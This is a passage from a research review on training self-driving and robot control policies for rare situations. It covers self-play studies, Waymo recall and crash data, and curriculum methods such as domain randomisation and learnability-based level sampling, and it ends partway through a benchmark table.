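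Wu and colleagues tested one policy on two sets of scenes, Val14 and InterPlan. Val14 contains mostly routine nuPlan scenes, and Gigaflow had scored 93.8 on it. InterPlan alters recorded scenes to create rare ones. Its eight kinds of scene include construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and overtaking with oncoming traffic. The table also includes two planners that follow hand-written rules and a simpler self-play policy from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026).

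| Planner | Routine scenes (Val14) | Rare scenes (InterPlan) |
|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 70.9 |
| Rule-based, PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 42 |
| Rule-based, SPDM with 60 candidate paths | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Simpler self-play | 67.2 | 42.1 |

TerraZero's result on rare scenes is the best evidence so far that broad coverage can prepare a driving policy for rare cases. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, TerraZero scored 71.3, about ten points above the best earlier learned planners. Wu and colleagues credit the rare scenes in training, but they did not train a version without them. Comparing TerraZero with the simpler self-play policy does not isolate the effect of those scenes, because the two policies also differ in reward and randomisation. The simpler policy trails TerraZero by 27 points on routine scenes and 29 on rare ones, so most of the gap on rare scenes may have causes other than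 training on construction zones or jaywalkers.

The test also favours TerraZero because InterPlan includes construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, and TerraZero's training included all three. A known friction range gave randomisation a similar advantage on Hopper. A test with hazards absent from TerraZero's training would better show whether this kind of training carries over to unexpected hazards.

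### Separating variety, scale and self-play

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, ran the best-controlled test of variety. They started self-play from between 10 and 50,000 recorded Waymo scenes, keeping the reward and the small amount of human data the same. Each scene supplied a road layout, starting positions and destinations, and the policy then controlled every agent. The policy caused a collision with a replayed human driver in 14% of tests when trained from 10 scenes and in 0.7% when trained from 50,000. Because the scenes came from an ordinary driving log, this shows the value of more varied starting points but doesn't test whether making rare ones more common helps.

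The number of maps seems to matter less. Wu and colleagues trained one policy on five synthetic towns and others on up to hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes, then tested them all on roads from several cities. Average safety scores ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740. The two results may be compatible because TerraZero generates new starting positions and destinations in every episode, whereas each of Cornelisse's scenes has fixed ones. Even five towns therefore provide a very large number of different situations.

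More driving may achieve little without more variety. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their simpler self-play policy for up to 100 billion steps. It hardly ever caused collisions when driving among copies of itself, but it caused about ten times as many among cars that followed standard rules for keeping their distance. That higher rate did not fall steadily with further training, and a richer reward didn't help. Vinitsky, a co-author of the study, had previously seen simulated robots adapt too closely to a single adversary in a similar way. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's range of driving styles an effective but resource-intensive remedy.

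More training helps when the traffic is varied. In one Gigaflow test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 10 billion training steps, cars in the farthest lane merged only some of the time, but after 100 billion, every car got through reliably. However, all the cars were controlled by copies of the same policy, so the test doesn't measure how well the policy merges among other drivers.

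There is less evidence that policies need to train among copies of themselves. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that learned from driving one car with a version that also drove up to ten of the cars around it. Self-play gave no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among replayed human drivers who never reacted. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with replayed drivers, fewer than the self-play policies did, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests among copies of themselves. Policies thus did best in the kind of traffic they had trained in, which is another reason to vary it.

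The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team randomised the vehicle dynamics by adding hidden errors of up to 10% in steering and acceleration. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues retrained Gigaflow policies without noise in the vehicles' movements, without randomised vehicle dynamics and without randomised rewards. They present the results as a bar chart without numerical values. Every version kept self-play, so the experiment can't show how much self-play contributed.

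None of these comparisons includes an attacker, and the studies of adversarial traffic are too small to make up for that. ADV-0's policies trained for at most a million steps, while those of Cornelisse and colleagues trained for 20 billion, so we would learn little about the effect of attackers by comparing their crash rates. An attacker might still find weaknesses in a policy with that much experience, as one did in the walking robot that had trained on random pushes. Finding out would require an experiment that compares training with and without an attacker, using equal amounts of simulated driving.

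### Adding a little human driving

Pure self-play can produce policies that drive well with each other but not with people. A car rewarded only for arriving safely has no incentive to keep a polite distance or drive at a normal speed. Gigaflow addresses this with a carefully designed reward. Cornelisse and colleagues used a much simpler reward, which gave a point for reaching the destination and took one away for colliding or leaving the road. They also added a small amount of human data.

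They first trained a network to copy 30 minutes of human driving and then froze it. During self-play, the policy minimises

ordinary training loss + 0.075 × D(human copy, policy)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actions the two networks would choose in the same situation. The policy can still depart from the copy where that earns enough reward, and it ended up driving far better than the copy did.

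| Training | Human driving used | Caused a collision with a replayed human | Collided among its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Thirty hours of human driving data worked no better than 30 minutes when the policy was tested against replayed human drivers. The human data also made crashes milder. Of the collisions that the self-play-only policy caused, 23.3% involved a sudden change in speed of more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2.0% for the policy with human data. This is probably partly because the policy with human data drove more slowly. But it left the road more often, in 1.4% of tests compared with 0.6%.

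The policy performed worse on hard scenes. On the 200 test scenes in which the car's path crossed other road users' paths most often, the share of tests in which the policy caused a collision rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, since replayed cars sometimes cut in abruptly. Cornelisse and colleagues still name hard scenes as the main area for improvement, and targeted training on them might help.

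*SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but keeps the policy close to a much larger model of human traffic. It scored 0.741 on a test of how closely simulated vehicles resemble human drivers, while TerraZero scored 0.740 without any human driving data. Such data may therefore be less necessary when the reward and the training traffic are rich enough, although SPACeR was clearly better at imitating pedestrians and cyclists.

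### From lists of objects to camera images

The policies described so far receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors, and may miss a cyclist or mistake a shadow for an obstacle. A policy trained only on error-free data has had no training in handling such errors. Simulating camera images for billions of steps takes far more computing power than simulating positions and speeds alone.

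Researchers have started working on two ways around this. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a fast simulator that produces an image from each car's point of view. It trains the policy with a method based on DAgger, in which a teacher supplies the right action for situations that the learner gets itself into. This takes much less experience than reinforcement learning, and copies of the policy still meet one another in traffic. TerraTransfer, which *SHRED* (2026) describes briefly, instead connects an existing self-play policy to a network that already interprets images. In both cases, a policy might learn from self-play how to negotiate a merge, but it would still need varied images to recognise a merge in fog.

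### Events that self-play cannot produce

Self-play varies what road users do with the bodies, roads and rules that the simulator gives them. It can produce traffic jams, near misses and wrong-way drivers that nobody scripted, but not a flooded underpass if the simulator has no water, or a mattress on the motorway if every object is a vehicle-shaped box. A policy can learn to obey a police officer waving cars through a red light only if the simulator includes the officer, gestures that the policy can perceive, and a reward for obeying them.

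Simulators can model even ordinary road users unrealistically. Gigaflow uses a scaled-down version of its car movement model for pedestrians, so they can't step sideways off a kerb. *SHRED* and TerraZero give pedestrians, cyclists and cars separate movement models. The TerraZero paper lists emergency vehicles, construction machinery and electric scooters among the road users still to be added.

Someone has to think of each added hazard and program it, which brings back the problem of incomplete lists. Generative simulators such as Waymo's make it easier to add the appearance of a flood or a stray animal. An attacker that could only rearrange traffic within the same simulator wouldn't solve the problem either, since it could steer a car into the policy's path but not put water on the road.

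## What deployed fleets show

Floodwater and police officers directing traffic both led to recalls of Waymo's robotaxis in 2026. Self-play cannot produce either one unless someone builds it into the simulator. The recalls show what still goes wrong in a system that drives far better than any policy in the simulator studies. Waymo must file a report on each recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Some of these reports give enough detail to tell whether the car missed something, predicted it wrongly or chose the wrong response.

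### Five recalls

Waymo owns all the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they may drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | Situation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Cars moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | Cars slowed for the water but did not stop |
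| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Cars drove into them at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | Cars entered the lanes and kept driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Officers directing traffic | A car moved off after losing sight of the officer |

The number of vehicles recalled mostly reflects the size of the fleet, since the cars share much of their software. There are far fewer known failures. The June recall, for instance, followed 13 listed events on only three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the 13 events are weaker evidence about construction zones in general than they seem.

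### Perception, prediction and priorities

The flood recall began with an empty car on a 40-mile-an-hour road in San Antonio on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. Because the car had already detected the water, it needed a better response, and training it to recognise more floods would probably not have helped.

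Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not cause the school-bus failures until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly predicted that it was in the bus's way and gave clearing the way a higher priority than staying stopped.

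Hard cases collected with an earlier version of the software might not have exposed this fault, because that version did not have it. Attacks aimed at an outdated policy also worked badly in the ADV-0 experiments. To catch the fault, engineers would have had to test the new release in school-bus scenes, either from a list of rare situations or from a search for the new version's failures.

The construction-zone failures had more than one cause. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area failures to not recognising the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

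The recall over officers directing traffic followed a collision on 8 May. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car-news site AutoSpies, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car obeyed the signal at first, so the failure seems to lie in how it handled the instruction once the officer was out of view.

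These cases suggest that the choice of training situations is only part of the problem. If a policy's objective gives too much weight to clearing the way for a bus, training it on more encounters with buses may not correct the mistake. The self-play policies in Tartu had a similar problem with red lights. The filings do not explain how Waymo trains or programs these priorities, so outsiders cannot tell whether more examples would have been enough.

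### Familiar hazards in new combinations

The recalls all concern situations that an engineer could easily list, and none involves an aggressive cut-in, the kind of danger that CAT and ADV-0 generate. School buses stop for children every school day, and road crews routinely close freeway lanes. Officers direct traffic less often, and cars seldom meet deep water on fast roads, but neither is hard to foresee.

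These incidents don't clearly favour coverage sampling, because Waymo already had at least two of the hazards on its lists. Xu and colleagues had included construction zones among their categories of rare driving in 2025. Waymo also showed a generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, about ten weeks before the car in San Antonio drove into floodwater. Neither example shows how many such scenes Waymo used in training, if any, and a company can list a hazard but still fail to train the right response to it.

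A list of rare cases can also leave out the combination of conditions that causes a failure. The recall concerns roads with higher speed limits than a cul-de-sac. In the Bay Area, a car may have faced cones and another hazard at once. Training could include many construction zones and freeway hazards but rarely both in the same scene.

An attacker might find such combinations faster. It could move a vehicle towards the car beside a row of cones, or time passing traffic to hide an officer just after the signal to stop. The attacker that toppled the ANYmal walking robot was effective partly because it could time its pushes. But an attacker in traffic could combine only the hazards that an engineer had built into the simulator. So when a policy fails in a familiar kind of situation, either method could be the better remedy.

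### Failures after the fixes

Waymo began installing its construction-zone update on 16 June 2026, and every driverless car had it by 29 June. The update improved recognition of the zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected a possible zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures. Even so, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury.

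On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service elsewhere too.

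The June update had also improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, but the situation with the police on Interstate 280 was different. Similarly, Shi and colleagues fixed a walking robot's weakness to pushes from one side and found that it still fell when pushed from the other. But no one outside Waymo can tell how much the update helped without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after June. It may have prevented most failures.

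Problems also remained after Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix on 17 November 2025. NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

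At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, an error by a remote worker. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked the worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport safety board, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A better driving policy might not have needed to ask the worker.

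NHTSA describes a different layout in the earlier incident that prompted the first federal investigation. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. "School bus" is one entry on a list of rare cases, but these incidents differ in how the car approached, what it predicted and what help it received. Training on more school bus examples would cover these incidents only if the examples varied in the same ways.

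### The crashes that remain

The recalls are a poor guide to Waymo's overall safety. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its benchmark for human drivers implies about 58 over the same distance. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
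|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 |
| Vehicles collide at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Vehicles collide sideways | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Other | 20 | 3 |

The benchmark adjusts for injury crashes that people do not report to the police and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It excludes freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about the driving that led California to impose its ban. *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers. It also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended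 40% less often.

Sideways and junction collisions most resemble the attacks used in driving simulators, where another vehicle pulls into the car's path. Waymo had 27 such collisions that caused injuries, or about one every ten million miles. Even if adversarial training had prevented all 27, it would have removed only about 15% of the company's injury crashes, and some of the 27 were probably unavoidable. Adversarial training may already have helped keep the number this low, but this is unclear because Waymo does not publish its full training mix.

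Rear-end collisions make up about half of the injury crashes, and in most serious crashes the other driver runs into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction.

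An attacker rewarded only for causing crashes could easily generate collisions like these, but many would be unavoidable, since a car waiting at a red light can rarely escape if the driver behind it fails to brake. Driving style may still matter when the car is moving. Smoother braking, for example, gives the driver behind more time to react, which might be one reason other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars.

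Some other crashes also depend little on the driving policy. In three of an earlier set of 45 serious crashes, a passenger opened a door into someone's path, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. A better stopping place or a warning to the passenger might prevent a few of these.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The company said the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. This crash is closer to the hard cases an adversary might create. Children often cross near schools at drop-off time, but a child who becomes visible only at the last moment is hard for any driver. A useful training case would have to let a careful car stop in time, perhaps by slowing down before the child appears.

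Crash counts and recalls measure different failures. The school-bus and closed-lane recalls involved no collisions, so those failures don't appear in the injury table. They could still be serious, because a car that enters a construction zone at speed may eventually hit a worker. A company that chose its training cases only from past crashes would miss these failures. If it used only recalls, it would give little attention to collisions with other drivers.

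### What companies say they train and test on

Waymo says it both generates rare scenes and searches for poor driving. Its World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos, the World Model can simulate hazards that the fleet has never recorded.

Engineers can control the generated scenes in three ways. They can change the car's own movements, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users. They can also use words to describe changes such as fog, snow or an entirely new scene. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

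Waymo's published examples from its World Model include a lion, a tumbleweed the size of a car, and a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Waymo presents these as rare scenes and does not describe an algorithm that searches for the ones its driving policy handles worst. The model could support such a search because its controls let users place other vehicles wherever they like, but as announced it is closer to broad coverage. Waymo says the model prepares its driving system for rare events and provides a more rigorous safety test, but it has not published a measure of how much the model improves driving.

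Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a separate AI system, called the Critic, that searches for undesirable driving in simulation and in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week. It flags unsafe or illegal behaviour as well as problems such as uncomfortable braking, so engineers can spend their time on the most complex cases. The Critic finds hard cases without having to create them. Waymo does not say what share of those cases goes into training or how it balances them with ordinary driving.

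In the August article, Waymo also prefers simulated traffic that reacts to the car over log replay, partly because reactive traffic makes reinforcement learning possible. On the road, a separate program checks each path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This program can prevent a crash even if the policy hasn't improved, so the fleet's safety record depends on more than its training data.

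Other developers are building similar tools. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), from the British self-driving company Wayve, describes a generator that can create a driving video from scratch, continue an existing one or edit part of it. Wayve intends it for both training and evaluation. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a generator that works inside a closed-loop simulator. A driving policy chooses its steering and speed, the AlpaSim simulator moves the vehicles, and OmniDreams generates the next camera images for the policy. Neither tool favours one approach, because engineers could use either with a wide spread of rare scenes or let an attacker choose the scenes.

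### What a comparison between fleets would take

No company has published a comparison of its fleet with and without a particular source of training cases. In 2022, Waymo's researchers compared ways of selecting data, but only on research models. Without a fleet comparison, nobody can attribute Waymo's low crash rate to rare scenes, adversarial cases or anything else in the training mix. Waymo also changed its sensors, maps, software and service areas while it collected these miles.

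Recalls are also a selected sample. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, so these violations are unusually easy to count. A car that handles a cyclist badly at a quiet junction may leave no such record. The filings also omit the many times cars handled the same situation correctly, so they cannot show whether a Waymo fails at one closure in ten or one in 10,000.

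Testing the effect on injury crashes directly would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Suppose a company added adversarial cut-ins to the training of half its fleet, and this halved sideways and junction collisions with injuries. At Waymo's rate of about one such collision per ten million miles, each half of the fleet would have to drive roughly 240 million miles before the expected totals reached 24 and 12. Chance alone would give the difference between those totals a standard error of about six, so a gap of 12 would be only just convincing. The combined total of about 480 million miles is far more than Waymo's whole driverless record to June 2026, and the company would have to leave the rest of the software unchanged throughout.

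A company could get an answer sooner by counting more frequent failures, such as wrongly entering a closed lane, and dividing the count by the number of closures each group of cars encountered. It could also run both versions of the policy through the same large set of simulated scenes. That result would depend on how well the simulation matched the road, but companies already have the recordings and simulators they need.

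## Randomisation that shifts towards failures

The reader who doubted adversarial cases in 2022 suggested combining them with domain randomisation, and several methods already did something similar. These methods start with random draws over many situations, measure how well the policy performs, and change the draws during training. Two of the earliest ran on real robots, but the evidence for the later ones comes almost entirely from simulation.

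### Wider ranges for a policy that copes

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI used to train its cube-solving hand. Training starts in one simulated world that matches measurements of the real hand. Each physical setting, such as friction, has a lower and an upper limit, and at first the two are equal. The program then repeats three steps:

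1. It picks one setting at random and fixes it at its lower or upper limit, while drawing all the others from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy in that world and counts the successes.
3. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit back in.

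The rest of the time, the policy trains in worlds drawn evenly from the current ranges. It also trains on the test runs, so it gets some extra practice at the edges of those ranges.

When the policy fails, this rule makes the worlds easier, which is the opposite of what an adversary would do. This prevents impossible worlds from dominating the training. But the program pushes only one setting to its limit at a time, so it can't single out a harmful combination of settings.

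Akkaya and colleagues compared training methods on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. They scored each trial by the number of successes in a row, up to 50. They ran 500 trials of each policy in simulation and ten on the real hand.

| Ranges | Training time | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by engineers | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
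| Automatic, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, later | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, same time as engineers' ranges | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run, more computing power | Not stated | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With equal training time, the automatic method did about five times as well on the real hand. The simulated test did not show this difference, possibly because it used the engineers' ranges. The automatic ranges were by then at least 1.6 times as wide as the engineers' on average, by the paper's measure of breadth.

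The engineers' ranges were out of date, though, because OpenAI had chosen them for an earlier version of the hand and simulator and had not retuned them. A policy from that earlier project scored 18.8 on the old equipment but only 4.0 on the new. The experiment shows that automatic widening can replace months of tuning, but freshly tuned ranges might have closed much of the gap. Automatic widening made little difference to the network that located the block in camera images. Its average orientation error on real images was 5.09 degrees, compared with 5.19 for ranges set by hand.

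Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the gradual widening mattered or only the final width. They took the ranges that the automatic method had reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch on each fixed set. All of these policies improved more slowly in simulation than the one whose ranges grew, and progress was slower when the fixed ranges were wider. This fits the failures on Half-Cheetah, where the policy never learned to handle a wide friction range that it faced from the start.

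### Searching within fixed ranges

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, kept the ranges fixed and changed how often training visits each part of them. A group of small networks proposes settings. The policy runs in each proposed world and also in a reference world with default settings. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the robot's movements which kind of world a run came from. Each proposing network receives the reward

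log(discriminator's probability that the run came from a randomised world)

so the proposals move towards settings that make the policy behave unusually. An extra term in the training pushes the proposing networks apart to keep the settings varied. This method looks for changed behaviour, which is only a rough sign of failure. A robot that sensibly slows down on ice also behaves differently from normal.

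In a simulated lunar lander, Mehta and colleagues varied only the strength of the main engine, from 8 to 20. Landing is harder with a weak engine. Uniform sampling produced a policy that failed with weak engines, while the active method produced one that performed nearly as well as a policy trained only on strengths of 8 to 11, a range the researchers had picked by hand. The active method sampled strengths almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy could handle them, and finally moved to weak ones.

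In another simulated task, an arm pushed a puck to a target. The puck slid after contact in only a quarter of the training worlds. Mehta and colleagues tested the policies on pucks that slid more easily than any in training. The active method beat uniform sampling in all but one of the regions they tested.

They also ran the policies on a small real robot arm, changing the motor torque in a reaching task and the friction in a pushing task. For each method and setting, five policies attempted 25 goals each. The active policies did about as well as the uniform ones or better, and their results varied less. The size of the gain on hardware is hard to judge because the paper gives these results as charts. The comparison suits the 2022 question well because both methods drew from the same ranges and differed only in how they sampled.

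In the same paper, when Mehta and colleagues first tried the lander, they let the engine strength go down to 6, although landing is almost impossible below about 8. Uniform sampling would have spent a seventh of its runs in that region. The active method concentrated on it and produced a useless policy, so they had to correct the range by hand.

In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) shifted sampling in the opposite direction, towards settings where the policy earns a high reward. They penalised departures from the original wide range to keep the method from settling on a few easy settings. For Hopper, they deliberately started with torso sizes from −0.1 to 0.2, which included physically impossible negative values. The method narrowed this range to between about 0.002 and 0.09, close to the range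 in which the task is solvable, and the resulting policies did better than those trained on the full range. Training the policy only on its worst 10% of runs offset the pull towards easy settings, widening the learned range to between roughly 0 and 0.14.

Koning (2024), in *Gradient based adversarial domain randomization*, combined random draws with an adversary more directly. The method draws a pendulum's mass and length at random, shifts them over several episodes towards values that lower the policy's return, and then draws again. The policy's worst-case performance was better than with plain randomisation, especially when difficulty changed abruptly between similar settings. Koning tested this only on a simulated pendulum.

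### Levels chosen by estimated regret

A sampler can end up choosing impossible settings if it favours failures, or easy ones if it favours successes. Unsupervised environment design aims to avoid both problems by favouring settings with high regret, where the policy falls far short of the best achievable result. In this field, a "level" is a complete simulator setup, such as a maze with a start and a goal.

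*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) formalised the problem and introduced a method called PAIRED. One network generates levels, and two policies attempt them. The generator's reward is

return of the second policy − return of the policy in training

The generator gets no reward for a maze with no way out, because both policies fail, and a large reward for a maze that only the second policy can solve. In the original experiments, policies trained this way did better on unfamiliar levels than policies trained with randomisation or against a worst-case adversary.

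The method in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) has no generator. The program draws random levels, scores them by how much the policy could still learn from them, and stores them. At the start of each episode it either draws a new level or replays a stored one, with probabilities given by

(1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

P(score) favours levels with high scores, and P(staleness) favours levels that the policy has not visited for a long time, since their scores may be out of date. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) gave this method a guarantee of robustness at equilibrium by having the policy learn only from replayed levels and use new ones only for scoring. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels and stores the edited levels that score highly, so simple levels can grow into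 complex ones.

The guarantees for these methods hold only if training reaches an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that provably converges when the level-chooser and the policy have exactly opposed objectives. The algorithm beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

A more basic difficulty in practice is that the replay methods can only estimate regret. They use a value network, which predicts future reward, as Gigaflow's second network does. One estimate, positive value loss, averages how far the run exceeded the prediction, counting only the moments when it did. Another subtracts the predicted return from the best return the policy has ever achieved on the level.

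### Testing the regret estimates

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether these estimates find useful levels. In their main task, a simulated wheeled robot uses lidar to avoid obstacles and reach a goal on a cluttered map. They took a policy trained with level replay and collected 2,500 maps, spread evenly across its success rates from 0 to 1. A useful score should be highest on maps that the policy solves only sometimes.

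Neither estimate did this well. The one based on the best past return rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour maps the policy could already solve. Positive value loss was weakly related to how much the policy could still learn, but it was noisy and also gave high scores to mastered maps. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value network is the cause, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't predict well how a run will end.

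The poor estimates affected the results. The replay methods and ACCEL did no better than plain randomisation with four robots on the same map, and all the methods had similar average success rates with one robot.

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimate with the learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a level. The factor p is the chance of a successful run to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The table compares this score with weighting by failure rate alone. The last two columns show the share of training each of three levels would get if shares were proportional to scores.

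| Success rate | Learnability | Failure rate | Share by learnability | Share by failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 84% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 16% | 3% |

Weighting levels by failure rate puts most of the training into the level that the policy never solves, which may be impossible to solve. The learnability score gives that level no weight and puts most of the training into the level that the policy solves half the time.

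The full method is called Sampling for Learnability. With its default settings, the program runs the policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half of each batch comes from those levels and the other half is plain randomisation, using new random levels. The program then draws and scores a fresh set and repeats the process.

### Performance on the worst levels

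Researchers in this field usually test policies on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues instead ran each policy ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels. They then reran each policy on the levels where it did worst and averaged only the new results. The rerun matters because a policy can do badly on a level by chance.

In single-robot navigation, Sampling for Learnability did better than plain randomisation, level replay and ACCEL on the worst levels, though the averages over all levels were similar. It also did best with four robots and in two grid-world tasks. The methods had equal computing time in the single-robot task, so the extra runs needed for scoring don't explain the gain there.

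They also tried weighting levels by failure rate. When they limited training to solvable levels, this did about as well as learnability on single-robot navigation. When they allowed all levels, it did badly because it favoured impossible ones. This is strong evidence that targeting failures can work and that unsolvable scenarios are usually the reason it doesn't. However, telling whether a driving scene is solvable is much harder than checking whether a map has a clear path to the goal.

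The learnability score doesn't distinguish impossible levels from those the policy has not yet learned to solve, since both score zero. A level with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of producing no successes in ten runs, and the program would then skip it. Half of each batch is drawn at random, which gives some protection against this. The score also requires a clear success or failure, though Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the reward for tasks without one.

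Others are still trying to improve the regret-based methods. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, agree that existing estimates miss challenging levels and find that the problem gets worse in larger environments. Their new estimate outperformed the old ones. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, combine regret with a measure of novelty. A level counts as novel if it leads the policy into states and actions that earlier training rarely covered. Their method therefore chooses levels partly for coverage, without needing anyone to list the rare categories.

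### Walking robots on difficult terrain

The benchmark in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, October 2026) gives the broadest comparison on robots. It covers 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with five random seeds for each combination. Eight numbers describe each level's terrain, including its slope, stair height and gap width.

Plain randomisation drew terrain evenly from the full ranges. The benchmark also included two simple variations, one that shrinks every terrain to a tenth of its full difficulty and one that gives each terrain a random difficulty between zero and full. The terrain curriculum, a method common in robotics, makes the ground harder when at least half the runs succeed and easier when the robot doesn't get far. It closely resembles OpenAI's automatic widening.

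The table shows success rates for two of the robots. "Random" terrain is at a quarter of full difficulty, and "new" terrain includes only types that no method trained on, such as regular stairs and waves. The last column counts how often a method was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 20 comparisons across all five robots.

| Training | Go1, random | Go1, new | Barkour, random | Barkour, new | Best or close |
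|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomisation | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 0 |
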